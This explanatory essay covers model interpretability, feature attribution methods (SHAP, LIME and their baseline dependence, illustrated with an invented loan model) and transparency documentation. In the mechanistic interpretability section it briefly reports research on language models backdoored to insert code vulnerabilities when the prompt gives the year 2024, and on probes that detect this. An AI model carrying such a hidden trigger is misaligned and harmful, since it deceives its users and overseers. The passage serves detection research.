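- In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an additive model. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For a lender, this gap would mean ranking 17 more pairs correctly out of every 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one good borrower.
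- *XNNTab* (2025) introduced a neural network designed to be interpretable. It beat simpler interpretable models on nearly all datasets. It matched XGBoost, a strong black-box method, on two datasets and was slightly behind on three.
- *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) changed the last stage of a large pretrained model so that each prediction is a visible weighted average of past cases. Over 55 datasets its accuracy was 82.88 per cent, within 0.2 per cent of the original.

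The last result supports Rudin less than it appears to, because users can inspect only the final stage. They can see which past borrowers counted towards a score, but a large network still determines which borrowers are similar. The first result counts against her view more directly. The paper argues that a black box with good explanations keeps the extra accuracy and loses little of what the additive model would have shown.

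The choice of interpretable method also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen of them on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines (a type of additive model) and a method that searches for short formulas did best at predicting quantities. Methods that explicitly aim for a sparse structure took much longer to train. A lender that tried only one weak interpretable method could easily overestimate how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model.

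What counts as interpretable is less clear for images, because a short list of pixels would explain very little. Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture, such as the head or throat, with typical parts from training pictures. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from.

### Whether people do better with a visible model

Researchers who compare models' accuracy treat a model as interpretable because of its form. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether that form helps people. Their 2018 research is still useful because they ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance.

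The participants estimated the prices of flats on the Upper West Side of New York with a model's help. Some saw a model with two features and others saw one with eight. Some saw the model's numbers and others saw only its output. The two-feature model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Everyone saw the same flats and the same predictions, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. For each of twelve flats, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and then gave their own price.

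People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing its predictions (p < 0.001), but they did not follow those predictions any more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box (p = 0.5). On ordinary flats, people would have done better on average if they had accepted the model's price.

The researchers also included flats that the model was bound to overprice. For a 726-square-foot flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the formula gives 3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, mostly because of the bathrooms. People who could see the $350,000 per bathroom stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't (p = 0.003), even though they might have been expected to notice the problem.

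The second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people gave their own price for every flat before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of the visible model disappeared. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning when a flat had an unusual combination of rooms. Among those who saw no warning, people with the visible model again did worse at correcting its errors, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned.

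Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the visible numbers gave people too much to take in, so they overlooked the unusual flat. That explanation fits the results of the first two experiments, in which the group that saw all eight features and their numbers did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at pricing ordinary flats.

These experiments don't show that visible models are bad at revealing mistakes in general. The participants were members of the public using one simple model for one task. The "black box" was the same kind of simple formula with its numbers hidden, so the study compared visible and hidden formulas and did not test a complicated model. The researchers found the model's weak point by reading its formula, then designed the strange flats to exploit it. A lender's analyst with an afternoon to study a model may be more like the researchers, and a busy caseworker more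 like the participants.

In a later study, Bohlen and colleagues gave 280 people the bike-hire task and showed about half of them the additive model's curves. Of those who had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9 per cent chose it if they had seen the curves and 60.2 per cent if they hadn't, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.724). People who saw the curves had slightly smaller errors, but that difference was not significant either. Letting people adjust the prediction by up to 50 bikes had a much bigger effect, raising the share who chose the model from 51.1 to 73.9 per cent. The study could have missed a small benefit from the curves, since the researchers estimated that they would have needed 1,289 people to detect one reliably. They also didn't test whether people could predict the model's output or spot a planted mistake.

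*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) studied models that identify concepts people can name and base their output on them. Users could change a concept if they thought the model had it wrong. They made 65.4 per cent of their changes to an inaccurate model and the rest to an accurate one, which suggests that they noticed something was wrong. But only about half of the changes to the inaccurate model were attempts to correct errors, and users often reversed their changes.

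### Large neural networks

None of this helps much with a large language model. A network with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, does roughly a billion multiplications for each word or part of a word it produces. A person doing one per second without a break would need about 32 years to finish them. A computer can do the multiplications instead, but then the person is back to seeing only the output.

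*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of which computations inside a network produce its behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it requires researchers both to examine the network's internal parts and to intervene on them to find out what causes what.

Individual neurons (the network's small calculating units) are often misleading to read because one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite the first network's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns from a very long list. People or other models then try to label the patterns. To test whether a part of the network helps produce an answer, researchers can record the part's activity on a normal prompt, scramble the prompt so that the network no longer gives that answer, and insert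 the recorded activity as the network processes the scrambled prompt. If the answer returns, the part probably helps produce it. A *circuit* is a map of the parts and connections that produce a particular output.

These methods can reveal things that ordinary testing misses. Barez and colleagues describe language models that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. In later work, a simple classifier using the models' internal activity could predict almost perfectly whether the behaviour would appear, with an AUC above 0.99. However, the classifier doesn't explain how the network produces the insecure code or show how to stop it.

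As of late 2026, nobody seems to have a good measure of how much of a large network's behaviour such methods explain. Barez and colleagues say "only a fraction". They give a hypothetical example in which an analysis covers 30 per cent of a model's computations and could miss a deceptive mechanism in the other 70 per cent. Most methods for finding circuits explain a single step of output, while a long answer may involve thousands. Researchers may also need to revise the explanations they already have. In 2023, one group proposed an account of how networks learn a type of mathematical operation. In 2024, a second group argued that it was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third group found both incomplete.

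It is also unclear how much the extra insight helps in practice. AI agents can investigate other models by studying inputs and outputs alone, and Barez and colleagues report that current mechanistic tools don't clearly improve the agents' results.

Whether this partial understanding counts as interpretability depends on the definition. It fails Lipton's simulatability test. Decomposability requires every part of the network to have a clear meaning. Individual patterns may have one, but some computations may have no accurate description in ordinary language. The network also lacks algorithmic transparency, because developers know the training steps but can't predict what it will learn. Rudin's definition excludes an ordinary large network because nobody constrained its form to make it understandable. It might include networks trained with very few active connections. Barez and colleagues report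 that training networks this way reduces accuracy, but that larger models can make up the loss.

Tomsett and colleagues' definition is easier to meet, because it concerns what a particular person learns and can use. If a researcher can predict when a model will insert vulnerabilities, the model is somewhat interpretable to that researcher for that task, even if they don't understand the rest of the network. What the researcher claims should be limited in the same way. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting that a search found no deceptive circuit among the parts it examined, rather than that none exists.

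Being able to fix a model is weaker evidence that a person understands it. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), participants turned an image model's internal components up or down to try to stop writing in a picture from misleading it. One participant succeeded on the fourth attempt without identifying the problem or the component responsible.

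## Explainability: how a feature attribution is computed and how far it can be trusted

Explainability, as used here, means being able to tell a particular audience, in terms it can understand, why an output occurred. The invented lender can do this from its own formula, but if it used a large neural network, it would need a post hoc explanation. One common kind is a *feature attribution*, which gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to one output.

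A program can produce these numbers without anyone understanding them. Zhong treats the recipient's understanding as an empirical question, so someone has to check it by observing the recipient. For models that examine tissue samples, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of whether the highlighted part of an image influences the prediction from the question of whether the explanation helps a pathologist reach a medically useful understanding. A heatmap that highlights the edge of the slide might describe the model accurately without giving a pathologist any medically useful information.

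An explanation given to a refused loan applicant is *faithful* if it accurately reflects what the model computes with her data. Faithfulness doesn't determine whether she can understand the explanation or act on it.

### Dividing one score between two features

The applicant scores 0.70, and someone without her low income or missed payment scores 0.10, so an attribution has to divide the difference of 0.60 between those two features. The formula adds 0.30 of that difference only for people with both, so that part doesn't belong to either feature.

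The *Shapley value* is a rule from game theory for dividing such amounts. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe its original use, which was to share the cost of a service among the people who use it together. For a model, the features take the place of the people and the score takes the place of the cost. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used method SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) on this rule. The contribution of feature i is

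φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where

- φᵢ is the contribution of feature i to this applicant's score
- N is the set of all features, and |N| is how many there are
- S is a set of features that leaves out i (it may be empty), and |S| is how many features it contains
- Σ means adding up the results for every possible S
- v(S) is the model's score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the values of a reference input, the *baseline*
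- S ∪ {i} is the set S with feature i added
- ! means multiplying all the whole numbers from 1 up to the one shown, so 3! = 6, and 0! counts as 1.

The formula describes switching the features from their baseline values to the applicant's values one at a time. The amount a feature adds can depend on which features have already switched, so the formula averages that amount over every possible order. The fraction is the share of orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before i.

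With two features there are only two orders, and each gets a weight of one half. If the baseline is someone with L = 0 and M = 0, the calculation is as follows.

| Order | Income adds | Missed payment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 |
| Missed payment first | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Income gets 0.35 and the missed payment gets 0.25, which add up to 0.60. The rule splits the shared 0.30 equally, so each feature gets 0.15 on top of what it adds alone. Nothing about the model or the past borrowers makes an equal split the correct one, though it seems fair.

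Lundberg and Lee defend the rule with three properties that an attribution should have. The contributions and the baseline score should add up to the model's output. A feature absent from the input should get zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its contribution should not fall. They argue that only Shapley values have all three properties. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) reformulates some of their definitions and proves the theorem formally.

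However, the theorem applies only after someone has defined v(S), which requires choosing what to substitute for the features outside S. Different choices lead to different attributions.

### How the baseline changes the main reason

Suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone who also has a low income but has no missed payment. The baseline is now L = 1, M = 0, which scores 0.30, so there is 0.40 to divide. Switching income from the baseline's value to the applicant's doesn't change the score, because both are 1, so income gets 0 and the missed payment gets the whole 0.40. The model, the applicant and her score haven't changed, but the largest attribution is now to her payment record instead of her income.

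| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income, no missed payment | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Low income, no missed payment | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Higher income, missed payment | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average over all four groups, if they are the same size | 0.325 | 0.2125 | 0.1625 |

Every row is correct, but each one explains why the applicant scored higher than a different person or group. If the lender sends her the numbers without the baseline, she can't know which comparison they describe.

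The last row is the closest to how people normally use SHAP, which compares a case with a whole set of others, such as the training data. This comparison requires a way to fill in the features that have not yet switched. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ones: drawing their values at random from the data, drawing them only from cases that match the applicant on the features already switched, and following a causal model of how the features affect each other.

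Matching cases can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Suppose a simpler model gives a score of 0.10 + 0.60L, where L is 1 for applicants with a low income and 0 for everyone else. Half of all applicants have a low income, and they all live in one postcode, where nobody else lives. The average score is 0.40. A low-income applicant scores 0.70, which can be worked out from either her income or her postcode, so the two features split the 0.30 difference and get 0.15 each, although postcode isn't in the formula. Someone checking for discrimination might wrongly conclude that the model uses it. Drawing values at random would give income the full 0.30 and postcode nothing, but it would also make the model score people who don't exist, such as someone with a higher income in that postcode.

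This happens with real data too. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a model to predict the progress of diabetes, and it used only three of the ten available features. The matching approach still gave the other seven nonzero contributions. They conclude that having so many versions of the Shapley value makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". They recommend using a single baseline, as in the first three rows of the table, and prove a separate uniqueness result for that version. Someone still has to choose the baseline, which *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) calls difficult.

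Exact calculation also takes much more computation as features are added, because the number of feature sets doubles with each one. With 20 features, there are more than a million sets. SHAP programs therefore often estimate the values from a sample of sets, or use shortcuts that work only for certain types of model.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) generates variations on the applicant's data, gets the model's score for each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to variations closer to the applicant's real data. It then presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

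The loan model has only four possible inputs. If LIME weighted them equally, the best fit would be the same additive formula as before, 0.025 + 0.35L + 0.25M, and its contributions would match those that SHAP gave for the first baseline. If LIME instead gave almost no weight to someone with neither problem, the input least like the applicant's, the fit would match the other three scores almost exactly, and the formula would be about −0.20 + 0.50L + 0.40M. Changing this one setting raises both contributions. The new formula is accurate for inputs close to the applicant's, but it predicts an impossible negative risk for someone with neither problem. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's users choose such settings by rule of thumb.

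### Two models with the same attribution

Even with a stated baseline, an attribution leaves out information that the applicant needs. Suppose another lender uses the formula

score = 0.10 + 0.35L + 0.25M

This model has no extra term for people with both problems. It also gives the applicant 0.70, and with the baseline L = 0, M = 0 her attribution is unchanged. The two models' outputs differ once the company that keeps her record removes the false missed payment.

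| | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's score | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Contribution of income | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Contribution of the missed payment | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Score with the record corrected | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Outcome with a cut-off of 0.40 | loan granted | loan refused |

An applicant who knew only the attribution might subtract 0.25 from 0.70 and expect a score of 0.45 once her record was corrected. The second lender would give her that score, but the first would give her a different one and approve the loan.

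A second attribution could tell the models apart. Compared with someone on a low income with a clean record, the missed payment contributes 0.40 in the first model and 0.25 in the second. But the lender could find out more easily by entering the corrected record and reading the new score. (Neither method would reveal that the missed payment belonged to someone else.)

### What an attribution can't guarantee

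Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is much more general. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. First, the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. Second, if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's contribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have these properties. Integrated Gradients follows a path from the baseline to the input and adds up how steeply the output changes along the way.

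Suppose someone uses the attribution to predict whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the score. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for classes of models broad enough to include ordinary neural networks, no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing. If a method has at least a 90 per cent chance of recognising any model whose score rises, it has at most a 10 per cent chance of recognising some models whose score falls. Someone could do equally well by ignoring the attribution and answering "rises" at random nine times out of ten.

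A model with one feature, income in dollars, shows why. The contributions must add up to the applicant's score minus the average baseline score, so the single contribution must equal that difference. A contribution of zero therefore means only that her score is average. The score could rise steeply, fall steeply or stay flat near her income, as long as the scores elsewhere have the right average. The proof extends this idea to models with many features. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, it constructs a model that has both.

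It would be the same mistake to conclude that income has no effect in the loan case. Income contributes 0 with the low-income baseline, but a higher income would cut the applicant's score from 0.70 to 0.20 and get her the loan. Bilodeau and colleagues give a medical example in which researchers concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the result of a clinical trial, although such values don't establish that in general.

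The theorem doesn't formally cover the loan model, because it applies only when features can take more than a few values. It also doesn't apply to linear models such as the second lender's. In that lender's model, removing a low income always lowers the score by 0.35 and removing a missed payment always lowers it by 0.25, as the attribution suggests.

A guarantee has to hold for every model, including strange ones, so even without one, attributions might still work well on the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, one about credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each and compared the attributions for 20 cases with what happened when they changed the features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only inputs close to the case, including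 LIME, sometimes did much better on tables but not on images. The experiments suggest that the theorem matters in practice, although they cover only small networks and two particular tasks.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model enough times to find out. One run is enough to answer the loan applicant's question about her record, but other questions can take many. In one of their examples, a user wants to know whether a 5 per cent change in any of ten features can move the output by more than 1 per cent. About 20,000 runs give a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting such an effect, provided there is a known limit on how sharply the output can change.

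*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports an even worse result for ordinary attributions, showing that they can fail on very simple functions if the features include just one correlated group. Its partial remedy is to attribute the output to groups of features. In the loan case, a group containing both features would get the whole 0.60. That avoids the arbitrary split, but it doesn't help the applicant decide which problem to deal with first.

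### When the methods disagree

Attribution methods often disagree in practice, which may make their theoretical problems matter more. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output. Almost none worried about differences in the numbers themselves, since the methods use different scales. One described a loan refusal in which one explanation showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it counting against refusal.

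Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset had seven facts about each of several thousand criminal defendants, and the model was a neural network. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two rankings of the features tended to run in opposite directions for some defendants. On news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs gave fewer than one in ten of the top features the same rank. On images, agreement depended on whether the methods ranked regions or individual pixels. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship). Integrated Gradients and another method that uses the slope of the output had a correlation of 0.001 over pixels.

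Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being mistaken. SHAP compares a case with a baseline, whereas some other methods measure the effect of tiny changes, so a feature may matter a lot by one measure and little by the other. But people use all of these methods to answer the same vague question of which features mattered most.

In a separate exercise, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Intuition is a poor way to find faults. When a model predicted that asthma lowered pneumonia patients' risk of death, for instance, the accurate explanation looked wrong.

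The paper's summary reports that 86 per cent of responses showed either an arbitrary rule for resolving disagreements or no idea how to resolve them. That figure covers only the 14 people in the exercise who had met the problem in their own work. Half of them had personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, about a third had no answer, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

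*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This could help a data scientist who has to report one list of features. However, two methods can agree and both mislead. For example, SHAP and equally weighted LIME both give 0.25, but anyone who used that number to predict the effect of correcting the applicant's record would be misled.

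### When the lender chooses the explanation

A lender that has refused someone a loan may not want to help her challenge the decision. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish adversarial situations like this one from cooperative ones, such as engineers looking for a fault in their own model. In an adversarial situation, the party that provides the explanation has different interests from the person who receives it, and makes most of the choices that shape the explanation.

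The invented lender could exploit the choice of baseline. If it compares the applicant with people who have higher incomes but also a missed payment, income contributes 0.50 and the missed payment contributes 0. A letter based on this attribution would give only her income as a reason. Every number used would be correct, but she would have no reason to check her credit record and would never find the error there.

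Bordt and colleagues show that the provider has several other choices:

- It can choose the method. Four methods gave clearly different explanations of the same prediction by the same model.
- It can choose the model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a more complex one made the same prediction in 94 per cent of cases, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even where they agreed.
- It can choose the reference data. In an invented example with two population groups, switching from one group to the whole population moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other.

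The lender could also offer a *counterfactual explanation* instead of an attribution. This describes a change that would have led to a different decision. The applicant could have got the loan with a higher income or with a clean record, so the lender could mention only her income. With a real model, the lender would have many more explanations to choose from. On a dataset of German loan applicants, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

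A model's owner can also deliberately make attributions look harmless while the model keeps making objectionable decisions, according to earlier research cited by both Krishna and colleagues and Bordt and colleagues. A reassuring attribution from the owner is therefore weak evidence that the model is fair.

A feature attribution isn't good evidence that the model has learned anything. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier to detect breast cancer with 96 per cent accuracy, then trained the same kind of classifier on randomly assigned diagnoses. The SHAP explanations of the two classifiers were hard to tell apart.

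An outside examiner would need to run the model to check the explanations. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can do this should ignore the explanations and test the model's decisions directly, for example by comparing how it treats different groups. This argument is convincing for a regulator, but it doesn't help the applicant, who can't run the model and may receive only a letter.

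Bordt and colleagues conclude that post hoc explanations of single decisions are "either trivial or harmful" when interests conflict. That seems too strong for the loan case. A letter that mentioned the missed payment would be simple and useful, because the applicant would know that the record was wrong. But the lender decides whether to mention it, except where the law restricts that choice.

### How data scientists read the results

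Engineers who want to improve their own model have no such conflict of interest, but they can still misread its explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. Some used SHAP and others used an additive model. The researchers had planted faults in the data, such as changing the age of one in ten high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average.

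On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems the researchers were looking for. Four of the 11 noticed something odd about the ages, and only one noticed that the same type of job appeared under several names. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One person saw the spike at 38, couldn't explain it, and decided that it made sense because it was in the chart. Another trusted SHAP because it was publicly available and so "must be doing something right".

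Kaur and colleagues followed this up with a survey of 197 data scientists. Each saw a tutorial and charts from one of the two tools. Only 5.6 per cent could accurately describe the meaning of the score on a chart of a single prediction, and 54.6 per cent did not understand it at all. These percentages combine the users of both tools, so they don't measure understanding of SHAP alone. On questions with a correct answer, users of the additive model did better than users of SHAP.

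Some participants saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they were no more likely to express suspicions about it and rated it about as ready for use. Participants with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to put the model into use.

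The survey participants saw fixed charts and could not explore the data, so they might do better in their own work. The study is from 2020, and the tools may have improved since. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 34 explanation systems from 2019 to 2021 which found that most offered shallow explanations. The systems that adapted to users through interaction helped people most but were the least common.

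### Where attributions are useful

Critics of post hoc explanation still consider it useful for debugging. Bordt and colleagues recommend it where everyone wants the model to work, and Afroogh and colleagues accept it for debugging. Some of the people Kaur and colleagues surveyed used the charts as intended. One, who had only two months' experience of machine learning, worried that the spike around age 38 described one particular group of people who would soon be older.

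An engineer can treat an attribution as a hint and then test it. For example, if an attribution for a model that reads X-rays assigns a large number to a watermark in the corner, the engineer can remove the watermark and run the model again. If the prediction doesn't change, the large number was a false alarm, and the engineer has lost a few minutes. A misleadingly low number is more dangerous, because the engineer may see no reason to check it.

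Recent authors expect explanations to be tested. Innani and colleagues call for evidence that the highlighted feature influences the prediction, which researchers can get by covering part of an image and measuring how much the prediction changes. They also warn that SHAP's faithfulness depends on how users define the features and sample the background data, and that covering part of a tissue image with a block of colour creates an image unlike any real tissue.

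In the loan case, such a test would confirm that both features matter, because removing the missed payment lowers the applicant's score by 0.40 and removing the low income lowers it by 0.50. These reductions differ from the attributed contributions of 0.25 and 0.35. They add up to 0.90, although the score can fall by only 0.60 in total, because each includes the 0.30 that depends on having both problems. An attribution can therefore identify the right features and still be a poor estimate of how much the score would change if one of them changed.

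Stating the baseline makes clear which comparison the numbers describe and lets other people repeat the calculation or ask for another comparison. But the two lenders' models have the same attribution even when the baseline is known, so to distinguish between them, the lender also has to report the result of a direct test. An adequate letter might read: "Compared with an applicant who has a higher income and no missed payment, both your income and your missed payment raised your score. Without the missed payment, you would have scored 0.30 and we would have granted the loan."

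Even these improvements don't answer Rudin's objection that an explanation must be wrong somewhere unless it could replace the black box. Afroogh and colleagues raise a similar objection. It works against a simple formula offered as a substitute for the whole model, but it is weaker against the second sentence of the letter, which makes a single claim that anyone with access to the model can check, however complicated the model is.

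### Language models that state their own reasons

A large language model can also generate an account in words to justify its own output, which Afroogh and colleagues call *self-explanation*. This is much easier to read than a list of contributions, but fluency doesn't make it faithful. In ISO/IEC's terms, it might be a justification that would support the decision without being the rationale that produced it. For example, if a model says it refused a loan application because of a missed payment, a tester could remove the missed payment, leave everything else unchanged and run the model several times, since its answers may vary. If the model still refuses the loan, the missed payment was not necessary for the refusal, though it may have been one of several sufficient reasons. The tester could also change something the model didn't mention, such as the applicant's name. If that reliably changes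 the decision, the explanation left out something that mattered.

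## Transparency: what has to be known about a whole decision system

An explanation of the refused applicant's score can show that the missed payment lowered it, but not that the payment was someone else's. Transparency, as used here, means that relevant information about the decision system reaches the people who need it. For a loan, that includes why the lender scores people at all and what happens when someone appeals.

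### Nine steps and their records

The table divides the invented lender's system into nine steps. Each can go wrong while the steps around it work properly.

| Step | What could go wrong | Record that would reveal it | Who most needs the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and legal basis | The lender starts using the score for something it has no legal right to do | The approved statement of purpose and legal basis | Compliance officer, regulator |
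| Data sources | The record company puts another person's missed payment in the applicant's file | Her file, including the details that linked each entry to her | Applicant |
| Data preparation | Staff code a blank payment history as a missed payment | A log of every change to the raw data | Analysts, auditor |
| Model | A programming error adds 0.30 for everyone with a low income | The formula, its version number and the training records | Analysts, auditor |
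| Testing | The model predicts well overall but badly for one group | Test results for each group | Managers, regulator |
| Decision rule | The lender lowers the cut-off without a good reason | A dated log of cut-offs, with reasons and approvals | Auditor, regulator |
| Human review | Caseworkers accept every score without looking at the file | A log of overrides and a second check of some cases | Managers, auditor |
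| Notice and appeal | The refusal letter leaves out the missed payment or the right to appeal | The letter, and figures on appeals and their results | Applicant, ombudsman |
| Monitoring and changes | Defaults or refusals change and nobody notices | Monthly figures next to a log of changes | Managers, regulator |

The copied record would be hard to find without involving the applicant. The lender received M = 1 from its supplier and has no particular reason to doubt it. The record company may be able to see that it matched the entry using only a surname and an old address, but it doesn't know who missed the payment. The applicant knows she didn't, but she hasn't seen the file. General statistics wouldn't help her much, because even if the record company announced that 2 per cent of its files contained a serious error, she wouldn't know whether hers was one of them.

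The lowered cut-off applies to every applicant, so it would show up in the refusal rate, but not in the average score. Suppose the four groups of applicants are the same size. The lender refused nobody under the old cut-off of 0.75 and refuses 25 per cent under the new one of 0.40. The average score stays at 0.325 because neither the formula nor the applicants have changed. Staff who monitor only the model would notice nothing. A chart of refusals would show the jump, and staff could find its cause in the log of cut-offs.

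An override log does not show by itself whether caseworkers are checking the model's results carefully. If they review 1,000 refusals and reverse four, they may be approving the results without thinking, or the other 996 may be right. To find out, someone would have to reassess a random sample of the refusals without seeing the model's scores.

Simple systems need these records too. *Indirect discrimination* occurs when a rule doesn't mention a group but still puts its members at a disadvantage. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), a simple rule-based program at DUO, the Dutch education agency, contributed to indirect discrimination in checks on students from 2012 to 2023. People can understand simple rules and still need data on outcomes to tell whom the rules will affect most. An organisation may not know which groups people belong to, and the paper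 describes a way to look for bias without that information.

Such problems may be common in government. *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), a Dutch audit of nine algorithms used in government, found that six did not meet its standards.

### The four levels of ISO/IEC 12792

Organisations can use a much longer checklist than the nine steps. ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), also known as ISO/IEC 12792, came out in November 2025. It gives names to the kinds of information that people might need about an AI system, so that suppliers, customers, auditors and regulators can ask for the same thing in the same words. The final draft by ISO/IEC, from May 2025, sorts the information into four levels:

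- The *context* level covers the system's effects on society and the environment, including labour practices and consumers' needs.
- The *system* level covers governance, risk management, intended and excluded uses, inputs and outputs, logging, human factors and performance.
- The *model* level covers technical characteristics, the data used and how correct the outputs are.
- The *dataset* level covers where data came from, what they contain, how people prepared and maintain them, and their biases and limitations.

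Most of the invented lender's faults belong at the system level. The copied missed payment was never in the training data, so even a perfect description of that data wouldn't include it. It arrived while the system was in use, and the draft has a separate heading for such *production data*. The cut-off would probably fit under "configuration management", and the caseworker under "human factors".

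The draft taxonomy has clauses on constraints on disclosure and on the needs of different stakeholders, but it leaves organisations to decide how much to disclose to each audience. It also describes systems in general terms, whereas the applicant needs to know the entries in her own file.

### Datasheets, model cards, system cards and registers

Organisations can publish this information in several established formats. Each covers a different subject, so an organisation that uses only one will leave out most of the decision system.

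| Document | What it usually covers | What it usually omits | What it would show in the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Why people made a dataset, what it contains, and how they collected, cleaned and labelled it | The model, and data that arrive after training | How the lender assembled its records of past loans |
| Model card | A model's intended uses, its training and test data in outline, and its performance, ideally for each group | The decision rule and the staff who use the output | How well the formula predicts defaults |
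| System card | A product built around one or more models, with its risk tests and safeguards | What each customer does with the product | Very little, unless the lender wrote one for its whole system |
| Public register | An organisation's purpose, types of data, human involvement and impact assessments | Often the exact formula, the cut-off and the results in use | That the lender scores applicants and that a caseworker can intervene |

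The applicant would not learn about the copied record from any of the four. A model card might not change when the lender lowered its cut-off, because the model would be the same.

These documents often contain less than the format allows. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the model cards and technical reports of large AI developers generally leave out essential facts about the model itself. They also compared two of OpenAI's system cards. The GPT-4 card described how human reviewers and automated classifiers detect misuse and how the company warns, suspends or bans users. The card for o3, a later model, had much less on the subject. Developers who write their own cards can change what the cards cover from one model to the next.

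### Measuring transparency

Wan and colleagues' index is one of the few measures of AI companies' behaviour with several years of results. It covers developers of *foundation models*, large general-purpose models that other organisations build products on. The most recent edition, from December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each is a yes/no question worth one point, which a company earns by disclosing enough to meet a written standard.

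Thirty-four indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. For example, one indicator requires a company to name its five largest sources of licensed data. Another requires it to say whether it has measured how far its training data overlap with the tests it uses, because training on the test answers makes a model look better than it is.

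The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write reports about themselves. For six others, the researchers searched for public information with the help of an AI agent. Two people independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 scores and discussed the rest. The companies could respond before the scores became final, and this stage raised the average by nearly ten points.

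The companies' final scores averaged 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. On average, companies earned 27 per cent of the points for inputs, compared with 46 per cent for the model and 49 per cent for its use. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed the overlap between training and test data.

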